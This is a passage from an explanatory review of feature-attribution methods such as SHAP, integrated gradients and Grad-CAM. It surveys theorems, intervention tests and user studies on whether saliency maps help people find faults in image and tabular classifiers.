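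The theorem shows that we can't infer a network's behaviour from integrated gradients or SHAP scores, even though both methods meet its two requirements. Sarpong and Commey are therefore not quite right to summarise it as showing that no method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

The problem occurs even in simple models. Bilodeau and colleagues considered f(x) = a·xⁿ − x at x = 1, with a drawn at random from a bell curve. For a range of baselines, the score and the slope had opposite signs in more than a quarter of cases. With n = 2, a = 1 and a baseline whose values average 0 and whose squares average 0.6, the score is (1 − 0.6) − 1 = −0.6, while the slope is +1.

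### Experiments with trained networks

Training might favour networks whose scores are informative, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three small-image datasets, and took 20 test examples from each dataset. The classifiers' average accuracies were between 80% and 100%. To measure how a network behaved, the researchers changed one feature at a time to 20 values within 10% of its range on either side of its original value, and recorded the output. For images, they did this for a sample of ten pixels.

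They then tested whether the scores could predict if raising the feature increased the output more than lowering it, and if the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every combination of dataset and question. On some of the tabular datasets, three simpler methods did much better: the plain gradient; SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input; and LIME, which fits a weighted sum to the network's outputs near the input. On images, all the methods did about as well as guessing.

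The image results are weaker evidence against heatmaps than they seem, because they concern small changes to single pixels. A person reading a heatmap looks at regions of hundreds of pixels and wants to know how the prediction would change if those regions were removed.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is a worst-case result. The scores come with no guarantee for an arbitrary model, but individual maps may still be correct. If a developer knows that the model is a weighted sum, most attribution methods recover its behaviour. The theorem does not cover methods that lack completeness, such as Grad-CAM, but that is not evidence that they are reliable.

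Plain gradients always correctly identify whether the output is sensitive to a sufficiently small change in a feature, and complete and linear methods can fail even at this.

For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the network many times on altered inputs. If the output can change at most L times as fast as the feature, n random trials within a distance δ detect an effect of size ε with a probability of at least

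1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

and never raise a false alarm. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five trials already detect the effect of one feature 92% of the time. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features that one varies together. For ten pixels, the researchers put it at roughly 20,000 runs for a detection rate above 90%. That is the price of a guarantee against every possible function of this kind. Checking one specific suspicion, such as the snow, takes far fewer runs.

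### Replies from 2025 and 2026

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, extended the negative result to plain gradients. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some way the model could behave on other inputs, beyond what the prediction already rules out. If the model could be any differentiable function, its gradient at an input is not informative, because a tiny ripple near that input can give a function any slope there. The same is true of gradients at any finite number of inputs.

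Gradients are informative if we know that they are bounded and cannot change quickly from one input to the next, or that they are stable near the input in question. A developer can look for instability by computing the gradient at several nearby inputs, but a few samples cannot prove stability. Günther and colleagues restricted their proofs to tabular data and required certainty rather than high probability. They accept that uninformative explanations can still provide useful hints for debugging.

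Their results also apply to corrections. For rich classes of models, finding an input with a different label is informative only if it is the closest such input, because every nearer input must then share the original label. Practical searches rarely guarantee finding the closest one.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, instead question the requirements. They show that, for smooth models, the score from any complete, linear method that gives no score to features the model ignores equals the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. For stable methods, the remainder is small if the model curves little. In the network where either patch of snow is enough, the gradient is zero, so the remainder is the entire score. They consider completeness too restrictive and keep only linearity. One of their replacement methods scores a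 feature by fixing it at its current value and averaging the output over all values of the other features. With one patch of snow in place, the contrast is 0.5 however much snow the other contains, so each patch again gets 0.5, but for a clearer reason than before.

Redundant features also limit what one can conclude about training data. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete (putting every pair of features in order) at once. If the left and right patches always occur together in training, one network may learn to use the left and an equally accurate one the right. A ranking that is faithful to each network changes after retraining, and a fixed ranking is wrong for one of them. This matters little for explaining one network's mistake, but it is a reason not to treat that network's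 ranking as a fact about the data.

### Testing a diagnosis by intervention

To test whether the suspected feature is necessary for the error, one changes it and runs the network again. The hard part is changing the feature without damaging the rest of the input.

*Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a test on a piece of code that a vulnerability-detecting network had rated 100% vulnerable. The researchers deleted 20% of its words. Deleting the words that a saliency map ranked highest lowered the rating by 72.33%, and deleting those that integrated gradients ranked highest lowered it by 72.39%. Deleting random words lowered it more, by 88.13%, and without that comparison both methods would have seemed to explain the rating well.

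He and colleagues found that this problem is worst with complex data, and proposed tests that avoid deletion. In one, they trained an image classifier to respond to a planted pattern and saved it at several stages. A faithful map should highlight the pattern more as the network learns it. In their example, the correlation between learning and highlighting was 0.979 for the saliency map and 0.607 for LIME. Such tests help in choosing a method, but they can't confirm the diagnosis of a particular error.

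Deleting a highlighted feature to test whether it caused an error can mislead, partly because networks react to the deletion itself. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026), a network correctly recognised a tumour in a brain scan, but switched to "healthy" when the researchers blacked out irrelevant parts and left the tumour visible. If the same network wrongly reported a tumour in a healthy scan, covering almost any region might "correct" the error and seem to confirm whatever the map had highlighted.

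Sridhar and colleagues compared several remedies:

| Remedy | How it works | Drawback for diagnosing an error |
|---|---|---|
| Better replacements | Fills the gap with average or realistic content | A realistic filling could put the snow back |
| Retraining | Trains the network on masked inputs | The new network may not make the same mistake |
| Changed architecture | Lets the network skip missing parts | May also change the network's answers |
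| Calibration | Adjusts the logits of masked inputs | Aims to restore the original answer, even a wrong one |

The paper's own method, calibration, replaces the logits z with Wz + b and chooses W and b so that masked inputs get the same labels as whole ones. It often removed more of the bias than the other remedies, although retraining did better on the brain scans. Because calibration treats the network's errors as correct answers, a developer should compare the results with and without it.

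Unnatural inputs also make it unclear what it means for a feature to be absent. Sarpong and Commey distinguish replacing the feature while keeping the others from averaging over natural inputs that share the remaining features. Averaging avoids unnatural inputs, but if the two patches of snow always occur together, every natural input with the right patch also has the left one, so the test can't show which patch the network uses. Replacement is better for diagnosing a network, provided there are controls for the damage it does to the input.

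A reasonable test of the claim that snow caused the error would go as follows:

1. Write down the expected result in advance, and measure the contrast as well as the label. A drop in the probability of "wolf" may only benefit "coyote".
2. Replace the highlighted region in several ways, for example with a blur, with the average colour and with bare ground from another photograph.
3. Do the same to many random regions of equal size and shape. If the highlighted region lowers the contrast by 1.0 and random ones lower it by 0.9 on average, the map has found very little.
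4. Remove the highlighted regions one at a time and together, in case either is enough.
5. If the map or a comparison suggests that something is missing, add it.
6. Paste the snow into photographs of huskies that the network classifies correctly, and paste an unrelated patch of the same size into the same photographs.

The shark experiment lacked the unrelated patch, and the test that masked one or two tokens lacked the random comparison.

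Another intervention, patching, replaces a unit's value inside the network with its value for another input. In the original husky network, the snow unit has a value of 2. Replacing it with the 0 from a snowless photograph changes the contrast from 1 to −1 and corrects the answer. Patching also needs controls, because combining values from two photographs may create a mixture that no real picture would produce.

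All of these tests leave the network's weights fixed. To show that a shortage of pictures of huskies in snow in the training data caused the error, a developer would have to add such pictures, retrain the network, and test it on new photographs of huskies in snow and wolves on bare ground. Retraining a second network with the same number of extra ordinary husky pictures would show whether the snow mattered or whether any extra husky pictures would have helped.

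## Whether these maps help people find faults in a model

The cause of a real mistake isn't known in advance, so it is hard to tell whether a map has found it. Researchers therefore build a network with a known fault and check whether its maps reveal that fault. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested 15 attribution methods this way in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, using four faults: misleading backgrounds, wrong training labels, accidentally reset weights, and inputs unlike the training data.

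### Birds on sky, dogs on bamboo

Researchers pasted every bird in the training set onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The trained network gave 97% of backgrounds with no animal in them the label of the animal they were paired with in training, so it had learned to rely on the background.

The researchers scored the maps by structural similarity, which is 1 for two identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated ones. They first compared each map with a strict mask that puts all the importance on the background and none on the animal. Thirteen of the 15 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70. With a more relaxed mask, all 15 scored between 0.78 and 0.98.

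A high relaxed score mainly shows that adding an animal hardly changed the map, because the relaxed mask uses the method's own map of the empty background. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies across noisy copies of an image, scored 0.98 with the relaxed mask and only 0.075 with the strict one. The strict scores are better evidence that most maps highlighted the background. The test still needed a second network trained on ordinary backgrounds, because that network's maps might have highlighted some bamboo too.

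### Wrong labels, reset weights and unfamiliar pictures

For the second fault, Adebayo and colleagues swapped the labels of 10% of the training images. They then compared maps of the same training image from two networks, one trained on it with the correct label and the other with the wrong label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, so a person looking at the maps would be unlikely to notice the wrong label.

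These maps can miss a wrong label because a network can use the same pixels to call a bird a bird or, after training on a wrong label, to call it a dog. Some of the maps also used absolute values, which hide a change of sign. The loss is a simpler clue. If the network gives "bird" a probability of 0.95 and the label says "dog", the loss is 3.0. In a small additional test, Adebayo and colleagues ranked training images by how strongly each one influenced its own loss. Finding a mislabelled image this way required checking 11% of the training set on average, compared with about half in random order.

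For the third fault, they replaced the weights of VGG-16 with random ones, from the top layer down. A map that explains the network's answer should change as soon as the top layer is random. The maps from guided backpropagation, DeconvNet and some versions of layer-wise relevance propagation hardly changed until the lower layers were random too.

Adebayo and colleagues point to a proof by Sixt and colleagues from 2019 that explains why. These methods keep mostly positive contributions on the way down, and repeated multiplication by positive numbers makes different signals more and more alike. Suppose each layer turns a signal (a, b) into (2a + b, a + b):

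| Signal at the top | After one layer | After two | After three | First entry's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (5, 3) | (13, 8) | 0.619 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (3, 2) | (8, 5) | 0.615 |

The two signals start out completely different, but after three layers they would produce almost the same heatmap. Negative weights can keep them distinct. If each layer instead turns (a, b) into (a − b, a + b), the signals end up as (−2, 2) and (−2, −2) after the same three layers. The contrast between two classes also enters at the top of the network, so a method that loses information from the top can't show why the network chose one class over the other.

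In the last test, the researchers took small pictures of clothing and compared maps from a network trained on clothing with maps from networks trained on something else. Plain gradient maps from the clothing network and from a network trained on handwritten digits had a similarity of 0.70, but their pixel rankings had a correlation of only 0.001. To the eye, both maps have roughly the same shape, so a map that looks sensible doesn't show that the network suits the input.

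### What 54 people made of the maps

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 54 people, most of whom had experience with machine learning, to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog classifiers. The participants saw photographs of dogs with the network's predictions and maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the network for sale. The table gives the median ratings for three of the five networks:

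| Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Planted backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Random training labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The participants firmly rejected the network trained on random labels, and most gave its wrong predictions as the reason. They were less sure about the network trained on images with planted backgrounds, and some still recommended it. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that people judge a network mainly by its predictions and fail to identify faulty networks from the maps.

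That seems too harsh for two of the three methods. Someone who sees a pug labelled "beagle" can reject the network without a map, so faults that produced obviously wrong labels could not test the maps. The planted backgrounds were a better test, because participants saw each breed on its planted background, where the network could get the breed right. In this test, the average rating with SmoothGrad maps was 1.98, compared with 3.77 for the normal network. With integrated gradients it was 3.05, slightly above the normal network's 2.81. The other two methods therefore seem to have raised some doubts, but the study had no group that saw the predictions without maps, and the strange backgrounds alone may have made people suspicious.

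### A hospital tag, a stripe and a blur

The participants in that study did not know what fault to look for, but the researchers who scored the maps did. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, separated cases where the fault is known in advance from cases where it is not. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. In each faulty network, one class in the training data had a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background.

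To confirm that a network relied on the planted feature, the researchers added the feature to images from other classes and counted how often the answer changed to the linked class. They called a network faulty if this happened in more than 85% of cases and normal if it happened in fewer than 10%. They then compared maps in three ways, again using structural similarity. The table shows the range of scores for the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients across the three tasks:

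| Measure | Maps compared | Desired score | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | Faulty network's map of an image with the feature, and an ideal map showing only the feature | High | 0.47–0.79 | 0.13–0.31 |
| Cause for concern | Both networks' maps of an image without the feature | Low | 0.32–0.42 | 0.22–0.38 |
| False alarm | Both networks' maps of an image with the feature | Low | 0.45–0.68 | 0.33–0.56 |

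Guided backpropagation had the highest known-signal scores for the tag (0.76 to 0.88) but also the highest false-alarm scores (0.68 to 0.73). Both are expected from a method that tends to copy any clear shape in the picture.

The maps did fairly well at confirming that a network relied on a tag when the researchers already suspected it, and results were similar for the stripe. The maps largely missed the blur, which covers the whole background and has no shape of its own to highlight.

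A fourth comparison weakens the good result for the tag. Adebayo and colleagues also took the normal network, which did not rely on the tag, and compared its map with the ideal map that shows only the tag. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient scored 0.76 for the normal network and 0.71 for the faulty one. On the hand X-rays, integrated gradients scored higher for the faulty network, as they should, with 0.67 against 0.46 for the normal one. A bright tag on a single map is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the tag.

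Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the cause-for-concern scores that maps of ordinary images don't reveal an unknown fault. But on their scale, 0.2 to 0.4 counts as weak similarity, so most of the maps did differ between the two networks. The conclusion still seems right in practice, because a developer usually has no fault-free copy of the network for comparison, and two normal networks might also produce rather different maps.

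### Telling people what to look for

The 2022 study also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a network for use. About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious features and told the other group nothing. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, the results of a concept test, influential training images or only the predictions. The concept test, called TCAV, measures how strongly a class score depends on a feature that the user has defined with example images, such as pictures with hospital tags. The median ratings were:

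| Group and network | Predictions only | SmoothGrad | Concept test | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not warned, normal | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Not warned, faulty | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Warned, normal | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Warned, faulty | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Only people who had been warned and saw the concept test rated the faulty network clearly lower than the normal one. People who saw SmoothGrad maps gave it a median rating one point lower, with or without a warning, so the maps may have helped a little. But among people who saw only predictions, those without a warning rated the two networks equally and those with a warning preferred the faulty one, so one-point differences in these medians are hard to interpret.

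### When a map highlights a harmless mark

The false alarms raise doubts about earlier successes, such as the discovery that a horse classifier relied on a source tag. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether the maps highlight a visible mark regardless of what the network has learned. They trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs in three settings. In one, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In another, it appeared on half of each, so it was uncorrelated with the class. In the third, the training images had no watermark.

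The first network clearly used the watermark. Its chance of ranking a random dog picture above a random cat picture was 92% when the watermark appeared mostly on dogs and 79% when it appeared equally on both. But its maps hardly differed from those of the other networks. In all three settings, pixels in the watermarked area received about twice the average importance when the watermark was present and about average importance when it was absent. The watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this measure, depending on the attribution method. Whether the watermark had been informative in training explained only 2% to 3%.

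Clark and colleagues attribute this to the watermark's brightness and sharp edges. They reversed the colour scale so that dark pixels had high values, then retrained the networks. Gradient SHAP and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation then gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without the watermark. The pictures still contained the same information, so this is another case of a map depending on which colour is coded as zero.

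Some of the extra importance can be correct, because a network that learns to recognise a dog underneath a watermark has to take the watermark into account. A map that shows this doesn't establish that the network treats the watermark as a sign of a dog. Clark and colleagues also used absolute values without tracing a particular class. Adding up signed scores over the watermark might separate the two cases, though the study did not test this. The total should favour "dog" if the network treats the watermark as a sign of a dog, and the scores should roughly cancel if it only takes the watermark into account to recognise the dog underneath.

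The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a similar experiment whose results favoured the maps. A network trained on images with a marker in one corner got 98% of marked images right but only 63% of unmarked ones. In marked images, the brightest point of the map was in that corner 96% of the time for saliency maps and 100% for Grad-CAM. For a network trained without the marker, the brightest point was rarely there.

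The faulty network's Grad-CAM maps also peaked in the empty corner in 92% of images without the marker, so a developer could have noticed the problem without seeing the marker. But developers can't rely on this. Bacha and George report that conventional attribution methods failed to expose shortcuts based on a patch in the training images.

The two experiments measured different things. A watermark can receive twice the average importance without containing the brightest point, so the location of the brightest point may be the better sign of a shortcut. The textbook's network also seems to have relied more on its marker than the cat and dog network did on its watermark.

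### Predicting what the network will do

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested understanding more directly than by asking people for a recommendation. In each of three tasks, about 240 people studied a few images and the network's answers to them, with or without maps. They then predicted the network's answers to new images without maps. The study also included a control map that marks eye-catching areas without using the network.

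In the first task, a network distinguished huskies from wolves by the background. Half of the answers shown were wrong, so people could not succeed just by knowing the animals. The second task involved two families of leaves that untrained people find hard to tell apart. The third used kit foxes and red foxes from ImageNet, again with half of the answers wrong. The table shows how often people predicted the network's answer correctly in the last of three rounds:

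| Map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| Control map | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 86.3% | 61.4% |
| Integrated gradients | 73.2% | 85.3% | 58.3% |

This is good evidence that ordinary people can use maps to find a visible background shortcut, even without a warning. Over the three rounds, Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and a method that covers parts of the image all helped significantly on the husky task. The leaf maps also helped, but less.

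None of the six methods in the study helped people with the fox task, which was the most like explaining ordinary mistakes. Colin and colleagues suggest that maps fail when the important parts of the two classes look alike. If a map highlights the ears of both kinds of fox, people still don't know which detail of the ears matters. Across the three tasks, maps tended to help less when the highlighted parts of the two classes were more similar. This fits the explanation, but three tasks are too few to establish it. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) repeats the result and also concludes that people may need more information than a map provides.

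Better scores on technical tests did not make the maps more useful to people. Colin et al. measured how quickly the network's score fell when they removed the highlighted pixels, and found that this did not predict which maps helped. The experiment with the vulnerability detector showed that such deletion tests have other problems too. He et al. report that debugging was much more effective when they used their alternative tests to choose a method.

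People may like a map even if it is a poor tool for finding faults. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether maps gave them enough information and made them trust the classification. Neither rating measures whether the students could spot a wrong classification, and a map that increases trust in a wrong classification does harm.

### Spotting single errors at a new hospital

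Hospitals may want to use these maps to flag individual wrong predictions. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested this with two networks trained on chest X-rays from one American hospital. They ran the networks on new images from that hospital, from Stanford and from two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the networks' reported findings were wrong, depending on the network and the site.

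The researchers scored each map by dividing the share of importance inside the chest by the chest's share of the image. If sensible maps go with correct answers, correct findings should have higher scores. For one of the networks, DenseNet-121, a randomly chosen correct finding had a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one 48% of the time at the training hospital, which is no better than chance. When the findings were compared by the network's confidence instead, measured as the distance from its decision threshold, the figure was 65%. In Hanoi the figures were 62% for the maps and 69% for confidence.

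The researchers fitted an error detector at the training hospital, with and without the map scores, and measured how well it ranked correct findings above wrong ones on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding the map scores never improved the result by more than about 0.01. In Hanoi, it made the DenseNet detector worse, because findings with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong at the training hospital but more often right in Hanoi.

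The networks' Grad-CAM maps had passed the test with reset weights, so passing that test doesn't make a map useful for detecting errors. However, a score for the whole chest is crude, because a map that highlights the wrong lung can score as well as one that highlights the disease. Also, no doctors tried to use the maps. The result is therefore strong evidence against this automatic warning, but weaker evidence that looking at a map wouldn't help a radiologist find errors.

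### How far the results apply to a known error

Most of these studies traced the score of one class to look for faults in the network as a whole. A developer investigating a known mistake also has the correct label and a specific image to edit, and can trace the difference between the scores of the predicted and correct classes.

Using the contrast instead of the class score could have given a different map for the networks with ten dog breeds or five age groups. It would not have changed the map for the bird and dog network, because that network's single logit is already the contrast between the two classes. The same is true of a chest X-ray network that decides separately whether each disease is present, since each logit already contrasts presence with absence.

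The choice of images also matters. If a network labels a picture of a bird on bamboo "dog", a signed map could show the bamboo counting towards the error and the bird counting against it. In the 2020 user study, people saw the network with planted backgrounds only on images where the background matched the breed, so both could support the same answer. None of the user studies gave people a known mistake, its correct label, a signed contrast map and a way to edit the picture together.

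Experts who have found real faults usually had some of these advantages. For example, the researchers who discovered that the horse classifier relied on a source tag could confirm their suspicion by editing pictures. Adebayo and colleagues also cite a wolf classifier that was found to rely on snow. These cases show that maps can suggest a correct diagnosis, but readers cannot tell from published successes how many faults other developers missed or how many suspicions turned out to be wrong.

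The 2022 study recommends starting from a specific suspicion. If a developer thinks a hospital tag makes the network predict "pre-puberty", they should choose X-rays with the tag and trace that class. Given the false alarms, they should also add the tag to other X-rays and see whether the predictions change, which is how the researchers identified their faulty networks.

### Comparing maps instead of reading one

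Some newer methods build the comparison into the test. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) tests for a suspected shortcut by comparing the network with a second one trained to recognise the suspected attribute, such as a patient's sex. If both networks rank the regions of the image similarly by importance, the first may be using that attribute. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) uses maps of known attributes in a similar way, then changes the regions those maps identify to see whether the network's performance changes. Both methods need someone to name the attribute first.

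*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) presents a method that tries to work without that knowledge. The method splits a network's internal activity into separate concepts and uses gradients to look for spurious ones. Suppressing the concepts it found substantially improved accuracy for the worst-performing group on two standard datasets, one of birds and one of faces. This suggests that gradients may be more useful for finding unknown faults when they identify an internal concept instead of a region of the picture.

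More varied planted faults would make it easier to compare these approaches. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) provides 130 object recognisers with 18 kinds of planted dependence, including dependence on colour, background and demographic cues. Researchers can adjust the strength of each dependence, so they could measure how weak a fault must be before a method misses it.

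*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) tests a method that compares predictions with a reference set of clean examples. The method changes the inputs, rather than using gradients, to measure how much a prediction depends on the image and how much on the accompanying text, then checks whether that balance is unusual for the reference set. At its stricter setting, it flagged every prediction that relied on a planted image marker and 73.8% of those that relied on planted text, with no false alarms. A looser setting caught 81.0% of the text cases but raised false alarms on 4.4% to 6.7% of clean inputs. If the shortcut were also common in the reference set, relying on it would not look unusual.
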